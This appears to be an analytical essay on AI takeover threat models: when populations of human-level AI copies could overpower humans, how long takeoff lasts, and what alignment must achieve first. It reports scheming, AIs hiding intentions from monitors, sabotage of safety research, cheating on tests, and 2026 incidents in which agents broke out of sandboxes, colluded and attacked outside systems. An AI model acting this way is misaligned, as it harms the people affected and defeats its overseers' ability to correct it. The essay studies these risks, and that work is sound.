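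Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are less precise than they look, because METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

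The group's view has also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would have taken about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, they judged that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, which suggests a much shorter takeoff. With a scale-up lag of six months, the shift in the deadline would shrink from a year to perhaps nothing.

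The record of past forecasts is a reason to take early dates for H seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Only company leaders had mostly expected too much, and the error was slight. But these predictions were about how soon capabilities would arrive, and nobody yet has a record of predicting how long takeoff lasts.

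Christiano had long defended a gradual takeoff, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted when he warned of losing control in the very near term. He told Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If that happened, G would be under a year, and the premise could bring the deadline forward by months at most. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that a week earlier Christiano had called takeover a high risk within three years. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

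His 10 percent can't be used as the hazard h, because the risk he describes comes largely from a rapid intelligence explosion, whereas h is the risk from human-level AI before superintelligence. If the whole risk at full speed came from the one-third of cases in which superintelligence arrived within the year, the chance of a takeover in those cases would be over 30 percent, and we could infer nothing about h. Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but this can't be used to estimate h either, because he expects superintelligence by then. Nobody in these debates has offered a good estimate of h, so the values of 2 and 10 percent used for it earlier are only illustrations.

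### How long scaling up might take

Forecasters have paid much less attention to L, and its value depends heavily on how a takeover would work. If human-level copies could take over from inside the company that built them, as in a weaker version of Christiano's scenario, L might be weeks or months. The company would already own the hardware and would want the copies to start AI research at once.

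If the AIs needed physical force, L could be much longer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Greenblatt described a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China build vast robot armies to compete with each other and the robots then seize power. He says this does not require very superhuman AI, but manufacturing the robots might take years even if both governments rushed.

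Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Two of them had already developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. If companies, hospitals and armies take a decade to hand important work to AI, human-level copies will have little access for most of that time, and L will be long. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, which would raise the takeover threshold and lengthen L further.

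However, they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If that made G shorter than L, superintelligence would arrive before human-level AI had spread far enough to be dangerous, and the basic formula would give no shift. But the same slow institutions might also delay a superintelligence's access, unless it could get around them where human-level AI could not. The extra term S accounts for this delay. With G at two years, L at eight and S at six, the shift is still zero, but the deadline under either view is eight years after H.

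The argument from slow institutions is weaker for an AI that escapes or secretly gains control of its developer, because such an AI does not have to wait for hospitals to change their procurement rules. Slow adoption would still limit its access, but less than it limits ordinary business use.

L could also be close to zero even if the AIs need wide access, because companies start using AI before it reaches human level. When a human-level model arrives, weaker models may already be working throughout the economy, with accounts, permissions and control of machinery. Companies could then replace the weaker models with the new one. People would have spent years adapting before H, so L would be little more than the time needed for a software upgrade.

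This is more likely when progress is slow, because organisations then have longer to adopt each generation of AI. A slow world could therefore have both a long G and a short L. If takeoff lasted eight years and upgrading took three months, the deadline would fall seven years and nine months earlier. Slow adoption after H protects people, but if progress is slow before H, they have time to build the access that a later model would inherit.

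### Whether the speed of takeoff matters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a short G. In *The Problem*, it argues that human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly, because progress has no special reason to stop at human ability. Its main historical example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

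Critics of the essay reply that this example is unusually favourable. Chess computers played at a level comparable to some humans by the mid-1960s, but took about forty years to become far better than anybody. Even in Go, about eight years passed between programs that played reasonably well and programs that no human could match. The critics' starting point is closer to that of G, which runs from a skilled ordinary worker to a system far better than the best humans at almost everything, a much wider gap than the one between a weak professional and a champion. However, neither game included a feedback loop in which the players redesigned themselves, so the examples cannot establish how long takeoff would last.

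In online discussion of the essay, some of its defenders said that the case for catastrophe does not depend on how fast AI improves. Even if progress is gradual, AI will at some point become strong enough to win for the first time, and a method that worked on weaker systems may fail then. One defender compared this to raising a dragon in a city, where experience with the dragon while it is small may not help much once it is big enough to defeat the army.

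The critics answered that several years of human-level AI would change what humanity could do. People would have clear evidence that AI was extremely important. Researchers could study near-human systems to see when they became misaligned, and use them for safety research and to guard against more powerful systems. One critic thought that a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely. The defenders doubted that anyone could predict those years well enough to rely on them.

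The critics are right that the argument should include these options, because they could change the probability of catastrophe even if they did not eliminate it. But the critics assumed that people could probably control human-level AIs during those years. If a large enough population of human-level AIs could take over, that assumption holds only until the population reaches that size. The "first time" that worries the defenders would then come before superintelligence.

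The time available for safe experiments is therefore min(L, G), which may be much shorter than takeoff. In the eight-year example, people have three years in which human-level AI can help them but cannot yet overpower them. If takeoff lasted twenty years, they would still have only three. They might develop better research and defences in the other seventeen, but they would have to rely on AIs that could already take over.

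## What alignment must achieve by the earlier date

If people have to rely on AIs that could already take over, those AIs must be aligned in some sense, but researchers need not have solved every alignment problem by then. "Alignment succeeds" can mean at least three things, and they are needed by different dates.

### Restraint, honest research and trustworthy superintelligence

The least demanding standard is restraint, which means that AIs do not try to seize power when they have a real chance of succeeding. They can still be lazy, careless or bad at their jobs, and they need not think like people. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. It is hard to find out whether they would, because nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a genuine chance to take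 over, as *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out.

Honest research is a higher standard, which AIs meet if they make a sincere and competent effort to ensure that the successors they help to build are safe. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full reliance on AIs, in which they would do virtually all the work of making their successors more capable and aligned, deal with dangers from other AI projects, and decide when to slow down. People could check little of this, so the AIs would need good judgement even on questions where nobody could tell them whether they were right.

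An AI could show perfect restraint and still fail at honest research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs with no intent to sabotage could still produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers could therefore miss the errors and accidentally deploy a misaligned successor.

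In an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Greenblatt roughly estimated the chances of the two kinds of failure. He considered the first AI capable enough to take over all safety work, and assumed that a company used 5 percent of its resources effectively to reduce takeover risk. He guessed that the AI would then have about a 15 percent chance of scheming, meaning hiding its real aims while working towards power. If it was not scheming, he saw a 20 percent chance that it would still not be good enough to take over the work. He called his modelling crude, but in his estimate failures without scheming are as serious as scheming.

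The third standard is trustworthy superintelligence, which means people can safely live alongside, and probably depend on, AIs they could never overpower. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That plan requires the earlier AIs to do honest research, but nobody has to know how to align a superintelligence when those AIs start work.

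Writers disagree about how high this last standard has to be. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when it could have unlimited power. The post says most humans would fail, including ethical ones. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) rejects the idea that developers must build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe. A lower standard might be enough if other AIs and human institutions could still keep a superintelligence in check.

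In the eight-year takeoff described earlier, restraint is needed by 2038, when the copies cross the takeover threshold, and trustworthy superintelligence by 2043. Honest research is needed once AIs take over the work of building their successors, which could happen when human-level AI arrives in 2035 or even sooner. If human-level AI could take over, restraint is therefore needed earlier, but the deadline for the hardest of the three problems doesn't move up.

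### Successors as a separate reason for an early deadline

The date by which AIs must do research honestly does not depend on whether human-level AI could take over. Even if human-level copies could never win a conflict with humanity, however many there were, they would still influence the next model's goals if they did most of the research on it. That model, or the one after it, may be able to win.

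Let R be the date when AIs take over this research. They must do it honestly by R, which is H + G − R before superintelligence, and the scale-up lag L does not affect this deadline. Suppose takeoff lasts six months and scaling up would have taken two years, so the earlier formula gave no shift. If AIs take over AI research three months before they can do everything else at human level, honest research is due nine months before superintelligence. The deadline for honest research can therefore be early even when a fast takeoff makes the takeover premise irrelevant to timing.

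*AI 2027* tells a detailed story of how this could go wrong. A misaligned model called Agent-4 stays inside the company that built it, does the company's research, and secretly aligns its successor, Agent-5, to itself. Co-author Eli Lifland explains why it stays in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An escaped AI would have few chips, because the leading companies control most of them, and people might notice it and unite against it. If it stays, the company gradually hands over its strategic decisions, and the government starts using the company's systems too. In the story, the AIs do not openly take over until 2030, but Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027.

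Agent-4 is already somewhere between human level and superintelligence, so the story does not prove that a human-level system could do the same. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why an AI would find it easy to align a more capable AI if people find it so hard. Lifland agreed that how hard the problem is for people and how hard it is for an AI are probably correlated. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted thought into the problem as human researchers could. He also suggested that copying goals a network already has may be easier than giving it different ones.

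The argument from extra thought is weaker for AIs that are no cleverer than the company's own researchers, although a large population of them would still do far more thinking. But human-level AIs could do harm by sabotaging the safety work even if they fail to pass on their own goals, because the successor may then be loyal to nobody, which is no better for people. AIs with no secret aims could produce much the same result by making the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

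In one respect, this deadline is softer than the one for restraint. A company that discovers a badly made successor can discard it and train another, as long as it finds out in time and still controls its computers, whereas a successful takeover is permanent by definition. The deadline for alignment also has no single date. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their frontier models have already contributed to their own development. The deadline depends on how many of the decisions that shape the next model people still make or check themselves, and that number can fall for years without anyone announcing a handover.

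### Whether the earlier task is easier

An earlier deadline leaves less time, but the task may be easier. Greenblatt argued in the same online discussion that people only have to align systems just capable enough to replace human researchers, and those systems can then align their successors. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly. Carlsmith calls a similar goal an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product". *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines it as AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

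Redwood Research gives several reasons for stopping near that level when people first hand over the work. Less capable AIs are less likely to be schemers. They are easier to oversee on any given task, which makes it easier to train them to do it faithfully. They are also easier to control and would have a harder time taking over. AIs about as capable as top experts might still run more than 30 times faster than humans.

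*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how the process might continue. Developers first train agents on machine-learning research that would take a human expert a year, where people can still reliably check whether the agents followed instructions. They then ask these agents to build a system that developers can trust with two-year tasks, which works only if building that system is itself a one-year task. The post suggests that many one-year agents could together grade one two-year agent, or train it on historical forecasting questions whose answers they know and it does not. Each new agent helps build the next, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

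The post calls this a "basin of instruction following", because systems that start out partly aligned would tend to become more so, as water runs to the bottom of a basin. If every handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that ten in a row all preserve it is only about 60 percent. In a basin, the risk of failure would fall with each handover, because each generation is better at the job than the last. If that risk started at 5 percent and halved each time, the chance of ten successes would be about 90 percent. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily developers could get into it.

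The post quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, and would admit this if it were honest. They argue that an AI able to solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before the problem was solved. The post replies that no individual AI has to be a genius, because thousands of trustworthy year-long researchers working together might achieve more than any genius. It adds that it is not obvious why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

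Commenters on the post objected that it assumed what it needed to prove. One recalled an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than grasping it and the human graders could not tell the difference. The commenter worried that AIs would likewise learn to produce alignment plans that only look right. Another pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a company can at least check automatically whether the model has tampered with the tests. There is no equivalent check for whether a proposed change to an AI will make it more obedient or merely better at evading oversight. This second objection seems more serious, because it applies even to AIs of ordinary ability.

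The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more general reply in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute accepts that alignment does not have to be perfect for things to go well, but argues that "partial alignment" is still likely to end in catastrophe, because an AI could be nice 95 percent of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a happy ending. It also points out that the AIs in the book's takeover story are not very far beyond human level.

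The reply is strongest against a lax standard of restraint. If an AI does bad research 5 percent of the time, other researchers may catch the errors and repeat the work, but an AI that behaves well except when it has a real chance to take power will have a record that looks excellent until it gets that chance. The reply is less convincing against the proposal to hand over research in stages, because partial alignment there is only meant to last long enough to produce something better.

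But the takeover premise weakens two of the optimists' reasons. Redwood Research counts it as an advantage that less capable AIs have a harder time taking over, but enough copies with enough access could cancel that advantage. Much of the optimism also depends on AIs not meeting a situation very different from their training. In a footnote, the post concedes that AIs early in the chain might be able to seize power, but argues that they would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like the ones they trained on. It contrasts this with putting AIs in charge of an autonomous army and telling them to do whatever they think best. A million copies doing one company's research would be close to the research case, but a hundred million running businesses, infrastructure and some weapons would be much closer to the army case, and a company could deploy that many without making the model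 more capable.

The number of AI copies also limits how much of their work people can check. If a company has a thousand people to review the work of a million copies, each reviewer has to keep up with the output of about 4,200 human workers. A reviewer may be able to judge any one piece of work from a human-level AI and still see almost none of the total. According to the post, AIs will probably do most of the oversight, so that the labour available for checking grows with the work. How well this works depends heavily on whether the AIs doing the checking have the same faults as the AIs they check.

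### How much the good behaviour of current AIs tells us

People who think human-level AI will be fairly easy to align often cite current AIs as evidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points to research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. Its author also tried to unsettle Claude with difficult ethical dilemmas and found that it answered much as a trustworthy person would.

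According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo's important disagreement is about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. They also disagree about how well AIs would treat people once they far exceed humans in numbers and cognitive power. Kokotajlo's forecast of an early takeover is hard to reconcile with the view that today's niceness will last. Erdil is less worried about the next few years, but much of that is because he expects slower progress, not because he expects AIs to stay nice.

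In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those of a median human, he would probably pick Claude's, though he thinks it's a close call. He is nonetheless very worried about future systems.

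Evidence from current AIs is probably a better guide to human-level AI than to superintelligence, because the gap in ability is smaller. It is also a better guide to honest research than to restraint, because companies already use models for research and can check the results. No current AI has had a hundred million copies with access to the world's infrastructure, so none has yet turned down a comparable opportunity to take over. How well tests before the threshold can predict behaviour after it is a separate problem.

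### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a human-level model, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. The risk depends on where the misalignment comes from.

If each copy developed its faults independently, about 10,000 of the million would be misaligned, and the number would almost certainly fall between 9,500 and 10,500. The chance that even half the copies were misaligned would be effectively zero. The other 990,000 could watch the misaligned copies, report what they saw and refuse to help them.

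But copies of one model all come from the same training. If the 1 percent is the chance that training went wrong, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy is misaligned and a 1 percent chance that all million are. The average number of misaligned copies is still 10,000, but that outcome never occurs. If training did go wrong, any copy that might have reported the others is misaligned too.

The main difference between a population of copies and a human workforce is that the copies are likely to share the same motives. A company with a million employees can be sure that some are thieves and fairly sure that not all are. Employees have different backgrounds and want different things, so a large conspiracy is likely to include somebody who objects. Banks rely on this when they require two people to approve a large payment. Approval by two copies of one model may provide little more protection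 than approval by one.

The same is true of research. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a successor's design. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. This could happen even if every copy were honest.

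Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They have different instructions, see different information and may spend months on different work, so a shared flaw might show up in some and not in others. A common origin also has an advantage. If researchers find a fault in one copy, they have good reason to check the others for it, and one round of retraining may fix them all, which wouldn't be possible with a large group of people.

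Developers could also deliberately make the population more varied. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a scenario in which AI researchers that simulate Yudkowsky build a diverse set of further simulations. These would probably go wrong in slightly different ways and could notice and repair one another's faults, though the post does not claim to know that this would work. It also describes a simulation that plans to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor, and suggests that developers might be able to detect that thought. A diverse population would help here only if some of its members did not share the plan.

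Using models from different companies is a simpler way to get variety, but these models may be less different than they look. Lifland told AXRP that he was quite uncertain how strongly alignment is correlated across AIs. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models from several companies about AI strategy and the long-term future, and found surprisingly similar preferences on many of the questions. The models mostly rejected bargains with rogue AIs, which is reassuring, but some endorsed sabotage to prevent what they saw as threats from AI. Gundlach calls the test exploratory, and it took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run.

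There is better evidence that some models favour their own model family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models in seven settings where they could help or harm other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for instances of their own family than for other models. Cassel and colleagues warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, although they can't tell whether real regard caused the behaviour. A company that wants an independent check on its AI researchers therefore has two reasons to use a reviewer from another family, since it is less likely to have the same flaw and may be less inclined to protect them.

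## Learning from failures as systems are deployed

AI developers rely heavily on iterative deployment, in which they release a system, watch what it does, correct what goes wrong, and then release a stronger one. They don't have to foresee every flaw, provided each one appears while it is still small enough to fix. If human-level AI could take over, developers would have less time to learn this way than they expect.

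### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of finding and fixing failures in a deployed model. The company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. When it was told to post some results only inside the company, it spent an hour getting round its restrictions and posted them publicly. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the rest to be minor, so it restored limited access.

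Learning from failures depends on people noticing a failure and surviving it with enough control left to correct the system. The failure must also share causes with later, more dangerous ones, so that fixing it makes those less likely too. For example, a company that stops a model from posting results in the wrong place has probably learned something about obedience during long tasks, but it may have learned very little about what the model would do if it commanded an army.

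OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the general case for this approach. The company used to picture the arrival of human-level AI as a single moment, which developers could practise for only by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It says this is why it held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees that arrival as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, developers never had to be less cautious about releases in order to learn from them.

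OpenAI does not claim that learning from deployment is enough. In the same statement, it calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), describes iterative deployment as one of the most important things the company has figured out, but says it is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He also expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious alignment problems together before going further.

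Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety relies on a similar picture. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. This assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow over time, because the inputs themselves could rise very fast if AIs start supplying the research effort. If one turn of the loop takes two months, four or five years of progress at the present rate would leave room for 24 to 30 turns. If automated research packed the same progress into one year, as in Greenblatt's median guess, there would be room for only six. Each turn would then have to handle four or five times as much progress, even if that progress were continuous.

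### When failures stop being survivable

The survivable stage ends once copies of the AI system are able to take over. In the eight-year takeoff used earlier, developers who fear only superintelligence would count on 48 two-month turns after the first human-level system, but only 18 come before that point. People could still learn a great deal about fraud, accidents and bad research in the other 30. But from then on, the first serious attempt to seize power might succeed and leave people unable to learn from later failures.

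A company can also leave the survivable stage without releasing anything new. If it runs a million copies of a human-level model and use doubles every two months, it will be running a hundred million copies in a little over 13 months. If the company tests carefully only when it trains a new model, nothing in that time will prompt it to test again.

Wider use makes rare failures easier to see. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every ten million tasks, and each copy does a hundred tasks a day. A thousand copies would produce one such failure every hundred days, while a hundred million would produce a thousand a day. As use spreads, developers should therefore learn much faster about faults that ordinary tasks can trigger. But they would get no early warning of a fault that appears only when the copies have a real chance of taking over, because no copy meets that situation until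 the population is already dangerous.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think this last kind of fault is the central difficulty of alignment. Their book divides the future into Before, when AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, and so must never try. Developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions where nobody could safely have tested it.

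Online material for the book compares this with making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Somebody might suggest making Bob the mock dictator of a town first, to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up or deny him the real job. Bullying a few neighbours under those conditions is very different from ordering an army to intimidate parliament. We would expect Bob to behave well in the town whether he was decent or a tyrant waiting for real power.

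Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways round the problem. Researchers could try to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over, or they could build a simulation convincing enough to make it believe it had one. Both methods depend on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI could take over. If the AI had built smarter successors by then, researchers would also need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time in conditions they cannot reproduce, as with some space probes, but they say those engineers understood their machines far better than anyone understands AI.

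The online material refers to an AI or a "system of AIs", so a large enough population of human-level copies would also put the world in the After period. One advantage over the book's scenario is that the copies could be the same model that researchers had studied when there were only a thousand of them. Bob would have more power but would be no cleverer, so researchers would still have to predict how he would use that power, but not how his mind had changed.

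### Barak's case for many chances

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied to the book online in autumn 2025. His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares see sharp divisions in what he considers a continuum. He expects successive models to gain capabilities and responsibilities gradually, with no single day on which everything changes. At each stage, developers would only have to move from problems they had already faced to slightly harder ones, rather than leap from stopping a chatbot that gives out drug recipes to stopping an AI that could conquer the world.

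Barak extends the story of Bob. Real developers would employ many generations of Bobs, first as interns, then as junior workers and managers, then perhaps as the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province. For the last Bob's takeover to be a surprise, every Bob before it would have to seem perfectly helpful. The Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else, and Barak thinks this very unlikely. There would also be many copies from several companies, and even if they all calculated correctly whether to act on their intentions, people would probably catch some of them.

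He does not predict that things will go well. He expects the harm AI does to grow roughly exponentially if alignment fails, and he says people are perfectly capable of wasting every chance they get. He also accepts that AIs built deeply into the world's infrastructure could do unlimited damage if they all turned malicious together, but he claims people would see many bad outcomes well before that.

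The number of failures people can learn from depends on how much worse each one is than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the first serious failure does $1 million of damage, and that people could not recover from one that did $10 trillion. If the worst failure grows tenfold with each generation of AI, there will be six failures in between to learn from. If it grows a thousandfold, there will be two. Both series are continuous in the sense that the damage grows by the same factor each generation, so Barak also needs that factor to be fairly small. He gives a partial, separate argument for this, which is that he expects companies to release models at a fast pace with modest differences between them. He agrees that a world in which one company used its models only internally would be much riskier.

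### Whether a weak system would give itself away

Several people who answered Barak accepted that capabilities would grow gradually but doubted that bad motives would become visible gradually too. An AI that wants power but can't yet take it has a reason to behave well, since people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Karnofsky's discontented population is in the same position, and a ruler who judged its mood by counting riots each year might wrongly conclude that everyone was content.

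One commenter described a simple model in which an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI acts once the estimate reaches 23 percent. Everything looks fine for 22 days. A very careful company might try to make the AI act sooner by causing it to overestimate its chances by five points. The AI then acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. The company has taken an 18 percent risk of a takeover to get one observation, and the commenter was not sure how the company could then stop a later AI from acting at 23 percent.

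Barak replied that this assumes the AI cares only about escaping and taking over. He asked why an AI that already ran a decent-sized company and had its own aims would keep pretending so that some successor could rule the world. He thought it would more naturally start pursuing those aims within the company, where people might notice. This seems right for aims that an AI can satisfy a little at a time, such as getting high scores or acquiring money, but less convincing for an aim that only lasting control would satisfy.

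Even an AI of that kind might make an early attempt with poor odds. If p is its chance of success now and q is its chance of getting what it wants by waiting, then, leaving aside everything else it values, it should act when p is greater than q. If it expects a model with quite different aims to replace it in three months, q may be close to zero, and an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success looks worthwhile. If it expects its successors to share its aims, q might be 50 percent, and the same attempt would be foolish. People are therefore more likely to get a warning from AIs that do not identify with later models. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to lie in wait for the benefit of a successor several generations later. One commenter thought a model might do that, while using the training data it produced to pass on its goals.

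Human history partly supports Barak. People have often revolted against poor odds and failed, as one of Karnofsky's critics pointed out about slaves, and those failures warned the rulers. But people revolt because they are suffering now, cannot wait several generations and misjudge their chances. AIs might share only the tendency to misjudge their chances.

Greenblatt gave Barak a harder case, in which all AIs above one level of capability can reliably hide their intentions and AIs can take over at some higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the AIs below the first level, which are bad at hiding, and whatever they learned would have to hold for AIs all the way up to the second level. Greenblatt broadly agreed that people will probably be able to study the problem in advance, but he thought this could easily go badly, especially if fast AI progress left researchers extremely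 rushed.

If human-level copies could take over through sheer numbers, the second level would be lower and the gap narrower. The gap might disappear, because the first AIs able to take over might still be poor at keeping secrets. If each of a million copies had a one in 100,000 chance per year of giving away a plan, people should expect about ten such slips a year. An early takeover threshold would therefore leave less time for learning, but it would also make a long conspiracy harder to hide, which supports Barak's argument.

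But the copies might not need a plan. Another commenter worried that an AI could decide not to consider takeover because it couldn't win yet, and that monitors could miss this one short thought. Copies that had never considered a revolt would have no plan to reveal by accident, and they could behave well with complete sincerity until their circumstances changed.

Developers may also destroy some of the evidence. A co-author of Barak's own research on scheming expected that observed misbehaviour would fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against the misbehaviour they can see. This would look like progress whether or not the models' underlying motives had improved. Kokotajlo similarly argued that because tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, successive models could look better aligned while the kinds that nobody can test for got worse.

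In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith considered how often people would correct such failures. If misaligned AIs sought power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage, he thought there was a 40 percent chance that this would grow into the disempowerment of nearly all humanity. So he thought people were more likely than not to contain even very large failures. But he did not treat warnings as a solution, because people can recognise a problem without knowing how to fix it, and competition may push them to use the systems anyway. His estimate also depends on how close a trillion-dollar failure is to a takeover, and the two might be close if human-level AI running the economy could take over.

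Kokotajlo told Barak he would change his mind if he repeatedly saw an AI scheme against its own company, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, cause further trouble, and then get caught, all before any AI could succeed. He said this would give people several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that power, but he did not expect to see even one such case.

### The 2026 incidents

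Something partly like this happened within a year. Four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet, whereas an AI agent at OpenAI escaped on its own through a previously unknown software flaw. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test run by the firm Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September. Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at the other three developers, so the four failures were not wholly independent.

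The largest case was the break-out at OpenAI mentioned earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were stuck on a very hard security test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them.

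OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate problem, which also wiped the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board within days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. That day, it also published its account of how iterative deployment had helped it correct the long-running model.

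OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. It had found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after it had trained several newer models. A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

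The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had been told that it had no internet access, and it kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. Anthropic had not foreseen anything this severe from its pre-release tests, although it had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models.

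### What developers learned and changed

Both companies concluded that cheating during training was an important cause. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then rewarded this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

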